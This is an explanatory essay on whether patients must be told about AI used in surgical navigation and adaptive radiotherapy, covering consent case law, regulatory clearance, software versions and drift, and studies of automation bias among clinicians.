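# Informed Consent to AI-Guided Treatment When the System's Risks Change

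## Consent law and the places where AI enters treatment

Informed consent is a patient's agreement to treatment after hearing what matters to the decision. Doctors have an ethical and legal duty to obtain it. A patient who suffers a harm that the doctor should have warned of may be able to sue, even if the doctor performed the treatment perfectly. Courts developed the rules for risks that stay fairly steady, such as the chance of paralysis after spinal surgery. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes those rules harder to apply. Since about 2020, hospitals have used software trained on earlier patients' images to help steer surgical instruments and shape radiation doses. The software changes as its maker releases updates, and two hospitals with the same product may run different releases on different scanners, with different staff checking the results.

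A woman with cervical cancer is about to have 25 sessions of radiotherapy. At each session, software will find her bladder, rectum and uterus on a new scan and work out a new dose plan while she lies on the treatment table. She has discussed the cancer, the side effects and the alternatives with her doctor, and has signed the consent form. What should her doctor have told her about the software, and what should the form have included about it?

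Professional guidance gives her doctor little help. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–ARS Practice Parameter on Informed Consent Radiation Oncology* (2022) lists what a US radiation oncologist should explain: the diagnosis, the nature of the treatment, common side effects and rare serious ones, the alternatives, the benefits, the consequences of refusing, and a few matters relevant only to some patients, such as pregnancy or a pacemaker. The list does not mention planning software. One entry, "the method by which the treatment will be given", might cover it, or might mean only that the radiation comes from outside the body. The College also warns that its guidance does not set a legal standard, so the doctor has to look to the courts for the legal duty.

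### What the law requires a doctor to disclose

Apart from a handful of recent statutes on AI, general consent law governs what patients must be told about medical software. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) reports that American states are split roughly evenly between two standards.

Under the older standard, the medical profession's practice determines what a doctor must disclose. In *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), a woman had suffered severe injuries from cobalt radiation after breast cancer surgery. The Kansas Supreme Court held that a doctor owes a patient "those disclosures which a reasonable medical practitioner would make" in similar circumstances. The duty therefore depends mostly on custom. If radiation oncologists do not ordinarily mention the software that outlines organs, a doctor who says nothing about it has probably met the standard.

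The other standard, set out in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), bases the doctor's duty to disclose on the patient's need for information. In that case, a young man had an operation for back pain without being told that it carried a risk of paralysis. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a risk is material, and the doctor must disclose it, when a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant in deciding whether to go ahead. The test is objective, so it does not depend on what the particular patient says afterwards. Cohen finds that courts have applied materiality vaguely, and that most of them keep to a familiar core: the diagnosis, the risks and benefits of the proposed treatment, and those of the alternatives, including doing nothing. In practice, the two standards can require similar disclosures.

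The United Kingdom moved to a patient-based test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her obstetrician did not tell her of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. They did, and her son suffered severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second part of this test goes further than *Canterbury*. A patient who tells her surgeon that she worries about computers guiding instruments has given the surgeon a reason to discuss the risks of navigation, even if most patients would not care. Interest in the software alone may not be enough, since the duty concerns risks and reasonable alternatives. The court also refused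 to reduce materiality to a percentage, so no fixed error rate would determine whether an AI system's risk is material.

A doctor can break the disclosure rule and still not be liable. In the formulation that Cohen quotes, an American claimant has to prove four things:

- the doctor failed to disclose a specific risk that the governing standard covered;
- that risk came about;
- the patient, or a prudent person in the same position, would have refused the treatment after hearing of it;
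- no exception, such as an emergency, excused the silence.

The American College of Radiology describes two further exceptions. A patient may ask not to be told, and "therapeutic privilege" lets a doctor withhold information if disclosing it would substantially harm the patient's health, but not to stop the patient from refusing treatment.

These requirements make it hard for the woman with cervical cancer to bring a claim. If the software draws her rectum in the wrong place, she has no claim unless she is harmed. Even then, she has to show that she or a prudent person would have refused the treatment, and the usual alternative, radiotherapy without daily replanning, has its own errors because organs move. The word "specific" is also hard to apply, because her form probably already lists damage to the rectum. Much of the disagreement over AI and consent is about whether that warning also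 covers damage that happens because software misdrew the rectum.

The legal duty to obtain informed consent is also narrower in some US states, where it applies only to surgery and other invasive procedures. Cohen writes that the duty in those states might cover AI used in the operating room but not machine learning that a doctor uses to decide which patients should take a drug that prevents HIV infection. Whether it covers external radiation, which involves no incision, depends on how a state defines the procedures that require consent.

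### Advice and delivery

In Cohen's opening example, a doctor recommends surgery to a patient with prostate cancer, partly because an AI system recommended it after analysing the patient's age, tumour size and records. This is decision support, in which AI informs a clinician's recommendation but does not carry out the treatment. An error leads to bad advice, but there is usually time to question it or get a second opinion.

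In treatment delivery, AI helps carry out the treatment, for example by guiding an instrument or shaping a radiation dose. By then the patient has already consented and may be unconscious. Staff have minutes, sometimes seconds, to notice a problem.

For consent, where an AI system's output goes matters more than whether a clinician approves it. A patient can discuss a recommendation to operate and refuse it, but never sees an adaptive radiotherapy dose plan, which is delivered a few minutes after a clinician approves it. Despite that approval, adaptive radiotherapy therefore belongs with treatment delivery. *CBCT-based adaptive radiotherapy and automated radiotherapy decision-making systems* (Wang and Wang, 2026) instead classifies systems by who makes the final decision, and calls a system decision support whenever a clinician still approves its output. That classification makes sense for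 engineers who want to know how much a machine does alone.

### Navigated and robotic surgery

Surgical navigation shows a surgeon where the tip of an instrument is on the patient's scan. Newer products add AI and robotics. In April, Medtronic (2026) announced that the first patients had been treated with its Stealth AXiS system, which combines AI-driven planning, navigation and robotic guidance for neurosurgery. In August, *Doctors Just Used AI to Perform Brain Surgery* (Landymore, 2026) reported that a London team had used an AI tool while removing a tumour from the base of a man's brain.

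An operation with such a system begins with the scan. The US Food and Drug Administration's clearance record, reproduced on Innolitics' *Stealth AXiS Cranial clinical application* (2026), lists one AI function for the cranial software, which is to draw the brain's white-matter tracts (the bundles of fibres that connect its regions) from a type of MRI scan. The surgeon uses the drawing to plan a path to the target. If the software draws a tract a few millimetres out of place, a path that looks safe on screen could cut through fibres the patient needs for speech or movement.

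The next step is registration, which matches the scan to the patient's head on the operating table. If the match is wrong, every later reading will be misplaced. Innolitics' *Navient Image Guided Navigation System (ENT) (955-NC-NC)* describes a system for ear, nose and throat surgery in which the surgeon touches landmarks with a tracked pointer and traces a path over the surface while the software computes the fit. Registration is largely geometry and need not involve machine learning. Surgeons commonly check the result by touching a point they can see, such as the bridge of the nose, and checking that the screen shows the pointer in the same place.

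During the operation, cameras or electromagnetic sensors track the instrument, and the screen shows its tip beside the planned path. In bench tests under conditions representing the worst case, the Stealth system's mean error was at most 2 millimetres in position and 2 degrees in angle. The clearance involved no clinical testing. Single readings can have larger errors than the mean, and major arteries run close to the working area near the base of the skull. Surgeons guard against errors by comparing the screen with what they see, feel and know of the anatomy, and stopping if the two disagree. This check is hardest in narrow, hidden spaces, where surgeons most want navigation.

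A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), examines TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, added machine learning that identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks. Reports to the FDA describe at least ten injuries between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly after the system gave surgeons the wrong locations for their instruments. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after injury to a major artery.

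Both stroke patients sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner says that no credible evidence connects the device or its AI to any injury. The public evidence is not enough to establish whether the AI contributed, because FDA reports are often incomplete and are not designed to establish causes, and Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims. The alleged fault also concerns locating instruments, which is done by registration and tracking, whereas the AI features Acclarent advertised recognised anatomy and planned paths. It may therefore be impossible to give a patient a figure for the AI's risk separate from the risk of the whole navigation system.

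In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) describe robots that mill bone to make room for an implant. The surgeon approves a plan and registers the anatomy, and the robot then removes the bone in a programmed sequence. If the registration is wrong, the robot cuts in the wrong place unless the supervising surgeon notices the error and stops it.

### Online adaptive radiotherapy

Pelvic organs move, which complicates radiotherapy for cancers there. The bladder fills, gas stretches the rectum, and the uterus shifts from day to day. Clinicians traditionally allow for this by irradiating a margin around the tumour. Online adaptive radiotherapy instead makes a new plan at each session, from a scan taken on the treatment table. *Cone beam computed tomography guided online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical Cancer* (Barten, Goudschaal and colleagues, 2026) reports a median session time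 of 33 minutes across 744 such sessions for 30 patients in Amsterdam, using Varian's Ethos system.

| Step (median time) | What the software does | What staff check | How an error could hurt the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and scan (5.0 min) | Builds a 3D X-ray image | Position of the patient, quality and extent of the image | A poor image spoils the outlines and the dose calculation |
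| Outlines (1.4 min to draw, 10.0 min to review) | AI outlines bladder, rectum and uterus; further software carries the target outlines over from the planning scan | Whether each outline fits the day's anatomy; they redraw those that do not | Radiation misses part of the tumour or hits a healthy organ |
| New plan (2.6 min) | Recalculates the original plan and optimises a new one | The result, at the next step | The plan contains spots of excessive dose |
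| Approval (3.7 min) | Runs a second dose calculation | Which of the two plans is better, and whether it is acceptable | Staff approve a faulty plan under time pressure |
| Second scan (1.8 min) | Produces a new image | Whether the uterus still lies inside the target area | The plan fits anatomy that has since moved |
| Delivery (2.7 min) | Controls the beam according to the plan | Progress of the treatment | Any error that staff missed reaches the patient |
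| Third scan (3.4 min) | Produces a final image | Whether the uterus stayed in place | Staff learn of a miss too late to correct that day's dose |

Reviewing the outlines takes the longest, and staff in Amsterdam had to correct AI-generated outlines in all 30 patients. Even good outlines can become outdated while the patient waits. In 11% of sessions, part of the uterus, usually a small part, lay outside the target area on the last scan.

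Zheng, Cummings and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Practice-Based Failure Modes and Root Cause Analysis*, examined failures across more than 1,000 Ethos sessions for 50 patients at the University of Rochester in New York State. The team delivered over 99% of sessions successfully. It counted nine as aborted, six of them because of bowel gas or a patient who could not hold a full bladder, which are problems unrelated to AI. Other failures came from the automation. In two sessions, the target had shifted beyond the reach of the device that shapes the beam, so the new plan was unfit for treatment, with spots of more than 150% of the prescribed dose against an intended limit of 107%.

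When staff reject a new plan, they fall back on the original one, which can also be faulty. Ethos automatically lines up the patient for the original plan by maximising the overlap between the day's targets and the planned ones. Staff cannot adjust the match by hand as they would in ordinary radiotherapy. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the resulting plan gave too little dose to part of the area the prostate had occupied, and in another it gave too much to the rectum. The team also found that one consistency check runs only after someone edits the outlines by hand, so automatic outlines accepted unchanged do not get that check.

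Other studies also find most of the danger in these places. *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* (Balaji, Wegener and colleagues, 2026) collected 300 ways the process could fail from eleven studies of several makers' systems. About half were rated high-risk. Human and process errors, such as loading the wrong plan or overlooking a bad outline, accounted for 144 entries, and the drawing of outlines for 124. The ratings are mostly hospital teams' judgements of how likely and how serious a failure would be, so they are weak evidence of how many patients have been harmed. But they suggest that the risk of a session depends at least as much on the people working with the software as on the software itself.

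### How much the machines do alone

People still control nearly all robotic surgery. Lee and colleagues' scale for surgical robots runs from level 1, where the surgeon makes every movement through the robot, to level 5, where no human takes part. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied the scale to every surgical robot that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* puts 86% of FDA-cleared robots at level 1 and 6% at level 3, where the robot performs a task by itself while a surgeon watches and can step in. Gumbs and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still describe most robotic surgery as remote control by the surgeon.

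They also name exceptions that have been routine for years. They rate laser eye surgery and bone milling as level 4 because the machine alters the tissue once the surgeon has set the parameters. One could dispute the number, since both involve a supervised step and not a whole operation. For consent, it matters more that these machines follow a programmed sequence, not one learned from data, so a milling robot may act alone without any AI. A navigation system that leaves every movement to the surgeon may still rest on a learned model that the next update will replace.

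In radiotherapy, a machine has long controlled the beam once staff approve a plan. AI has taken over much of the outlining and planning that leads up to approval. Wang and Wang reserve "fully automated" for systems that choose and authorise a change of plan with no human review of the case. The Ethos sessions in Amsterdam and Rochester do not qualify.

### Versions, drift and differences between hospitals

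"Adaptive" has two meanings here. Adaptive radiotherapy adjusts the dose plan to the patient's body. In AI regulation, an adaptive system keeps learning from new data after it enters clinical use, while a locked system gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. Radiotherapy can therefore be adaptive even when its software is locked. *CBCT-based online adaptive radiotherapy of the bladder* reports that Varian supplies the AI outlining in Ethos in a form certified for every installation, and that hospitals do not configure it. Innolitics likewise describes the AI in Medtronic's cranial software as locked. Operating rooms that learn from their own cases are still mostly a plan. Gumbs and colleagues believe that few French hospitals are close to having one, but they call this an impression that they have yet to test with their survey.

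Even a locked system may not produce the same result each time. In 10–15% of the Rochester sessions, the machine output in the new plan differed from that in the original plan by more than 20%, often with no matching change in the patient's anatomy. Zheng and colleagues attributed this to random variation in the planning software but judged the plans valid.

A version is one fixed state of a system's software and model, in use between two updates. Versions can differ in method as well as performance. *Automated planning architectures for online adaptive radiotherapy* (Cui, Chan and Zheng, 2026) compares descriptions of the Ethos planning engine published in 2020 and 2025. In the 2020 description, the software puts more weight on whichever clinical goal the plan is meeting worst, while in the 2025 description it adjusts the plan to raise a total score across all the goals.

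Drift is a change in a system's performance that occurs because patients, equipment or practice have come to differ from those in its training data. It can happen even if the system is not updated. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* gives an example from radiotherapy, where imaging protocols vary and a model that outlines organs may get worse over time as it processes scans unlike those it was trained on.

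New versions and drift can both change a single system over time, which the philosophers Joshua Hatherley and Robert Sparrow call diachronic evolution. Rochester moved from Ethos 1.0 to 1.1 in October 2021 and installed a better scanner in April 2024. A patient treated there in the summer of 2021 and another treated three years later could have signed the same form for, in effect, different systems.

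Copies of a system can differ between hospitals at the same moment, which Hatherley and Sparrow call synchronic variation. This can happen even when the software is identical, because hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and staff. In Rochester, a radiation oncologist, a physicist and therapists were typically all present while the software replanned the treatment. In Amsterdam, specially trained therapists ran most sessions themselves, with a doctor and a physicist on call.

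## The view that consent to the treatment already covers the AI

The woman with cervical cancer has signed a form that probably warns her of damage to the rectum. On one view, her doctor needs no further consent to use the software. She has accepted the treatment and its risks, and the software is part of how the hospital delivers that treatment, like the scanner or the treatment table. Her doctor should answer truthfully if she asks about it, but has no duty to bring it up.

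Cohen makes a careful but tentative legal case for this view. He concluded in 2020 that an American doctor who does not mention AI usually does not breach the duty to obtain informed consent. He was writing mainly about decision support, and he lists surgery among the situations where a patient's claim is more plausible, so his argument needs rechecking when AI guides an instrument or influences a dose.

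### One input among many

Cohen's main argument treats an AI system's output as one more thing a doctor draws on when deciding what to recommend, like half-remembered lectures, the habits of the doctors she trained with, journal articles and the outcomes of her recent patients. Nobody thinks she has to list these influences, and a patient would find it strange if she did.

Under the professional standard of *Natanson*, the duty to disclose follows medical custom, and Cohen's impression is that few doctors mention the simpler computer aids they already use. He admits that hardly any custom exists for a new technology. Under the patient-based standard of *Canterbury*, he finds it implausible that a court would treat one input to a doctor's reasoning as material.

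Custom can change, though. *Contouring in transition* surveyed 163 radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries, and about two thirds said they used AI outlining routinely. A court could now ask what doctors who use it ordinarily tell their patients. On robotic surgery, the medical publisher JMIR quotes a surgeon, Jazini, who says he has "an extensive discussion" with patients and shows them examples. If enough doctors did the same for it to become customary, saying nothing to patients would be harder to defend, even under the older standard.

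The "input" argument fits treatment delivery badly, because an outline of the rectum drawn while the patient lies on the table played no part in the decision to recommend radiotherapy. Cohen raises a better argument in a footnote. Courts generally treat consent to a treatment as consent to the many small steps that make it up, which is known as bundling. In *Sinclair v. Block* (1993), a Pennsylvania court held that a doctor needed no special consent to use forceps during a birth, because forceps were simply a tool to carry out the plan the patient had accepted on admission. Planning software could be a tool in the same sense. Cohen asks where AI falls within the bundle but does not answer the question.

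There is also a practical reason for bundling. A patient choosing radiotherapy needs to know how often it damages the rectum. She has less use for knowing how much of that damage comes from bad outlines, trapped gas or poor positioning. If her hospital takes its figure from patients treated with the same software and checks, the figure already includes the effects of the software's errors, and naming the software would not change her estimate of the risk. This is probably the best argument for the view, but it depends on where the figure comes from, because a rate measured before the hospital installed the software could be too high or too low for her.

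The comparison with forceps has limits too. An obstetrician decides where to place forceps and feels the resistance as she pulls. Outlining software produces the first outline of an organ, and deciding where the organ ends used to be a clinician's job. A court might reasonably ask whether such software is a tool or does part of the doctor's work.

### Clearance as a reason for trust

Clinicians often cannot explain how a learned model reached its output. Cohen imagines a doctor who chooses a treatment by astrology or by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, and any reasonable patient would want to know that. He argues that relying on an unexplainable model is better than this, provided the doctor has good reason, which he calls an "epistemic warrant", to believe that the model improves decisions.

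The doctor does not have to gather the evidence personally. Doctors recommend aspirin without explaining how it works, and most know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. They rely on the FDA's approval. Cohen suggests that a similar review could justify relying on an AI system.

The strength of the comparison with drugs depends on what the regulator examined. The FDA's review of IDx-DR, an AI system that screens for diabetic eye disease and one of Cohen's examples, included a clinical trial with 900 participants. But the FDA cleared Medtronic's Stealth AXiS software for brain surgery without clinical testing. Its bench tests give a surgeon grounds to trust the displayed position, but much weaker grounds to believe that the system improves patients' outcomes.

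A navigation system also differs from a pill, which is the same in every hospital, because its accuracy depends partly on the staff who match the scan to the patient's head. No regulator watches them do this. A doctor who relies on clearance as a reason not to discuss the AI therefore has the strongest case when the hospital uses the product much as the maker tested it.

Cohen sees a further problem with the rule his reasoning leads to, under which doctors must disclose AI only if it lacks a regulator's review or some other sign of reliability. He is not sure that a reasonable patient would draw the line there. He also asks why, if the aim is to make companies submit their products for review, one wouldn't require the review directly.

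### Experience, substitutes and conflicts of interest

The usual consent case concerns a doctor who failed to mention a risk of the procedure. Cohen finds that such cases help little with questions about AI and turns to three less common kinds of case.

In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a patient became quadriplegic after surgery on a brain aneurysm. She had asked the surgeon about his experience, and he had said he had operated on comparable aneurysms "dozens" of times, but those cases had been easier. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a reasonable patient would have considered his inexperience material because it affected the comparative risk of the operation. AI raises a similar issue if it lets an ordinary doctor work at a specialist's level, because the doctor might be underqualified without it and the patient might want to know that.

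Cohen gives the comparison little weight. Most courts that have considered the question have rejected any duty to disclose a doctor's experience, reasoning that only information about the procedure itself is material. In *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001), a Pennsylvania court rejected a consent claim even though the patient had asked about the surgeon's qualifications and received a misleading answer. The court suggested that she might sue for fraud instead.

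Two cases about unfamiliar equipment are closer to treatment delivery. In *DeGennaro v. Tandon* (2005), a dentist injured a patient while using equipment she did not know well, in an office that was not ready for business. A Connecticut appeals court held that a reasonable patient would have wanted to know this when deciding whether to find another dentist. In *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012), a Utah hospital moved a child for a CT scan using a ventilator a company had brought in for a sales demonstration. The ventilator failed, and the child died shortly afterwards. The court held that a hospital has its own duty to obtain consent when it authorises the use of unfamiliar equipment.

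Few courts have followed *Nguyen*, but the two rulings would apply to a hospital's first weeks with a navigation system, and perhaps to its first weeks with a heavily revised version. Under their reasoning, a duty to mention the system would weaken as staff gained experience, and it would not apply to a team like Rochester's, which has completed more than 1,000 adaptive sessions.

Cohen says he would rely on the cases about substitute surgeons if he had to argue for a breach of informed consent. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient had asked for Dr Pirozzi to remove his kidney stones, but Pirozzi was off duty that day and two of his partners operated. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), the Oklahoma Supreme Court held that a doctor must get the patient's consent before having a non-doctor perform significant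 portions of an operation and thereby exposing the patient to a heightened risk of injury.

The analogy is weak for decision support because patients do not generally assume that their doctor reaches a recommendation alone, and a recommendation leaves them time to seek another. Cohen tests the analogy by imagining a famous diagnostician who secretly leaves the diagnosis to a junior colleague. He thinks the patient might have a claim, but worries that the example is persuasive because the diagnostician is famous. In a similar example, a urologist secretly advises a patient on breast cancer. Cohen suspects that readers are reacting to possible malpractice more than to the lack of consent.

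The substitution cases apply more strongly when AI helps carry out the treatment. A patient who chooses a surgeon expects that surgeon to do the operation, and cannot object once under anaesthetic. Many consent claims fail because the patient cannot prove that an undisclosed risk caused the injury. A substitution claim can avoid that requirement. In *Grabowski v. Quigley* (1996), a different surgeon began a back operation and the chosen one took over midway. A Pennsylvania court let the patient sue for battery, which is unauthorised physical contact. A patient who proves battery can recover nominal damages even if the contact did no harm.

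Even so, the analogy is loose. In *Perna* the chosen surgeon was absent, whereas a surgeon using navigation is in the room, holds the instrument and remains responsible. A patient invoking *Hurley* would have to show that the AI took over a significant portion of the operation and made it riskier. A robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches is closer to that situation, though it may contain no AI. The strength of the analogy depends on how much the clinician controls what the machine does. Cohen suggests that if a court accepted it, the doctor might have to tell the patient whether a regulator had reviewed the system, how often it errs, and when the doctor overrules it.

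The third comparison is with conflicts of interest. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without disclosing that he planned to develop a cell line from its white blood cells. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests, unrelated to the patient's health, that may affect their judgement. Undisclosed AI arguably affects a doctor's judgement too, but hospitals usually adopt it to improve care, whereas the doctor in *Moore* had an interest that could conflict with his patient's.

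The comparison becomes more convincing when a hospital buys AI to save money. Outlining software saves staff time, and in *Contouring in transition* about 41% of respondents said it saved 11–20 minutes per case. That is fine if plans stay as good or staff spend the saved time on checking. The situation would start to resemble *Moore* if a hospital accepted worse plans to treat more patients.

### When a doctor should speak up

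These comparisons lead Cohen to four exceptions.

The clearest exception is when a patient asks whether the doctor relied on AI and the doctor falsely denies it. The patient may then have a good informed consent claim, although *Duttry* shows that some courts would leave her to sue for fraud instead. This exception currently protects few people because few patients know to ask.

A doctor should also tell the patient about the tool when there is no good reason to trust it. In treatment delivery, this could include a cleared system that staff use on patients or scanners very different from those it was tested on.

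The next case is near-automatic adoption, where clinicians routinely follow the AI's output. Cohen would most like the law to require disclosure here and where there are no good grounds for trusting the AI. He is especially concerned about hospital policies or insurers' rules that stop doctors from disregarding it. Online adaptive radiotherapy fits this case only partly, because staff can redraw any outline they dislike but cannot override how Ethos positions the patient for the original plan.

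The last exception covers AI that a hospital uses to cut costs, or for some other goal that may conflict with the patient's interests.

Even in these four situations, Cohen thinks it "far from easy" to find a duty to disclose in existing law. A patient who established one would still have to prove the other elements of the claim. According to its abstract, the later chapter *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent* (Cohen and Slottje, 2024) considers the uncertainties that AI creates under existing law and proposes a way forward based on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient work through the choice together. The abstract does not withdraw the 2020 conclusion, but a doctor who followed this approach would probably tell patients more than the law requires on Cohen's 2020 reading.

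### Who answers for the software's safety

A policy argument also supports this view, and it would hold even if the case law were different. The hospital and the regulator can inspect a model, retrain it and judge whether its outlines are good enough, but a patient cannot. A hospital that responds to doubts about its software by adding a paragraph to the consent form passes the problem to the patient, who is least able to solve it.

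Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) develop this argument in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, such as cutting into someone's body, and they worry that hospitals will use it to excuse AI that has not met proper standards of safety, effectiveness and fairness. Hospitals do not ask each patient to approve their sterilisation procedures or their standards for buying equipment, because those have to be good for everyone. Patients rarely read or understand the long forms they already sign, and often their only alternative is to go without care at that clinic.

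They also object to one of Cohen's exceptions. They agree that a reasonable patient would want to know if a diagnostic tool lacked evidence of accuracy. But they argue that a doctor who has credible reason to believe an AI tool is faulty should not use it, even with the patient's consent.

Cohen also raises practical objections to telling patients everything. A sentence saying that the doctor consulted machine learning among other inputs would meet the requirement without teaching the patient anything. Long lists of disclosures make serious risks harder to pick out. A duty to disclose that applied only to hospitals using AI would discourage hospitals from adopting it, even where it was safer than their competitors' care without it.

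This is a strong argument against treating disclosure as a substitute for safety, but a weaker one for not telling patients about software that is already safe enough to use, since a hospital can both test its software and disclose it. Spector-Bagdady and London themselves support consent where the patient has a real choice. Their example of AI without such a choice is an alert in the medical record that flags patients at high risk of sepsis. Neither patient nor clinician can usually opt out of it.

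Patients often have more alternatives when AI is used in treatment delivery. A surgeon may be able to operate without navigation, and a radiotherapy patient may be able to have conventional treatment with a wider margin around the tumour. Where the hospital offers treatment both with and without the AI, consent is meant to let the patient choose between them.

### Whether supervising clinicians catch the errors

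Several of these arguments assume that a clinician checks the software's output before it affects the patient. If clinicians catch nearly every error, the AI adds little risk and is just another input to their decisions. The comparison with a substitute surgeon is stronger if clinicians miss many errors, because some of those errors then reach patients. Even then, treatment with AI could be safer overall than treatment without it, so a high rate of missed errors would not by itself create a material risk.

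The main worry is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. The size and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons, warns that surgeons may passively accept a wrong recommendation.

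A controlled, two-phase experiment in 2026 tested this in robotic surgery. Morais, Godbole and colleagues published it in *Surgical Endoscopy*, and STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), an item in a newsletter for surgeons, summarises the results. In the experiment, 19 surgeons worked with 20 still images from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays suggesting where to cut. The overlays looked like AI output, but the researchers had made them up, and some were wrong on purpose. The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones.

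The surgeons could therefore tell good suggestions from bad, but not very well. Their overall accuracy was 65.4%, which implies that they saw about 160 correct suggestions alongside the 71 wrong ones. A surgeon who accepted every suggestion would have been right about 69% of the time. The surgeons rejected 28 wrong suggestions and about 37 correct ones. Their review may still be worthwhile, since a cut in the wrong place can injure a bile duct, while rejecting a correct suggestion may require only a moment's thought.

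Surgeons could catch more or fewer errors in an operating room than they did in this experiment. A surgeon looking at a still image cannot move the camera, pull on the tissue or wait for a better view, which all help to expose mistakes. The surgeon also cannot harm anyone, which may make it easier to click "accept". Some of the 43 acceptances may also have come from surgeons who would have chosen the same wrong place unaided. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that a supervising surgeon will catch most errors, but it does not reliably estimate how many would get through with a real product.

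Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

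In both experiments, about three in ten of the suggestions used to test clinicians were wrong. A hospital would probably not keep a product that was wrong that often. Clinicians using a more accurate product would encounter fewer errors, but they might also trust it more and check it less.

Other researchers have found much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) put automation bias among pathologists at about 7% "in its purest form", close to the 6–11% reported in earlier research. The pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment. Time pressure may have made the errors more severe. It did not make the bias more frequent, though the study had few cases in which to detect such an effect.

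*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports a result of similar size. Leon and colleagues had surgeons rate advice from five language models on complex heart operations. After seeing expert answers, the surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way.

The 7% and 60.6% figures count different things, so they cannot be compared directly. The order of events probably matters too. The pathologists had formed a view before they considered the AI's suggestion, and they tended to stick to it. In online adaptive radiotherapy, the software draws first and staff start from its outline. If people tend to stay near their starting point, staff are more likely to leave the software's mistakes in place.

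Evidence from radiotherapy is consistent with this. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues studied patients with bladder cancer at University Hospital Essen in Germany and found that the accuracy of the outlines after a physician's review depended strongly on the accuracy of the AI's draft. They concluded that automation bias made treatment less precise when the target had a complex shape. Automation bias may not explain the whole link, because an organ that is hard for software to outline is often hard for a physician too. Either way, patients whose AI draft is poor tend to get a worse final outline.

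*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* compared outlines that physicians drew by hand with AI outlines that they had adjusted. The adjusted outlines varied less, both between physicians and when the same physician repeated the task. This consistency is valuable because two patients with the same anatomy should get much the same dose. But physicians will also agree with each other if they all start from the same AI outline and leave the same mistake in it.

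On the other side, *Clinical Use of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence-Based Software for Autocontouring* found that automatic outlines, followed by careful review from a radiation oncologist, saved time without affecting the quality of the treatment plan. The review took place during ordinary planning, without a patient waiting on the table. The Amsterdam staff did have a patient waiting, and they corrected outlines often enough to show that they were not approving the drafts automatically, but the number of corrections does not show how many errors they missed.

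As a further safeguard in radiotherapy, a medical physicist reviews the plan. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites Ford and colleagues' finding that this review is the planning step most likely to catch an error before it affects a patient. Checklists have improved detection further. But the main American guidance for this review predates the spread of automated planning, which brings its own errors. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes users entering the wrong prescription or safety margin, so that the software builds the plan around the mistake. In an online adaptive session, staff have only a few minutes to notice such a mistake, and in Amsterdam the physicist was usually only on call.

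## The view that patients should be told when AI shapes their treatment

Many writers on medical ethics think that a doctor who uses AI in a patient's care should tell the patient, even where the law does not require it. Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, calls this the disclosure thesis and describes it as commonly accepted. He identifies four arguments for it, based on risk, patients' rights, materiality and autonomy, and rejects them all.

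Those who favour disclosure disagree about how much the doctor should say. Some would be satisfied if the doctor said that AI was involved. Others want the doctor to name particular dangers. A larger group thinks it depends on the tool, so the doctor should explain some systems in detail and need not mention others.

### AI's role as a material fact

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026) opens with a patient whose trusted doctor tells her that an MRI scan shows no tumour. Weeks later she learns that an algorithm had ruled out the cancer. The result may well have been right, but Rodriguez objects that the patient relied on a person to reason on her behalf and nobody told her that a machine had done it.

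On this view, AI's role in a medical judgement is itself a material fact under *Canterbury*, whatever the system's error rate. Rodriguez points out that courts already care who makes a decision when another surgeon steps in, trainees take part, or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. Cohen doubts that the substitute-surgeon cases extend to AI that only informs a recommendation.

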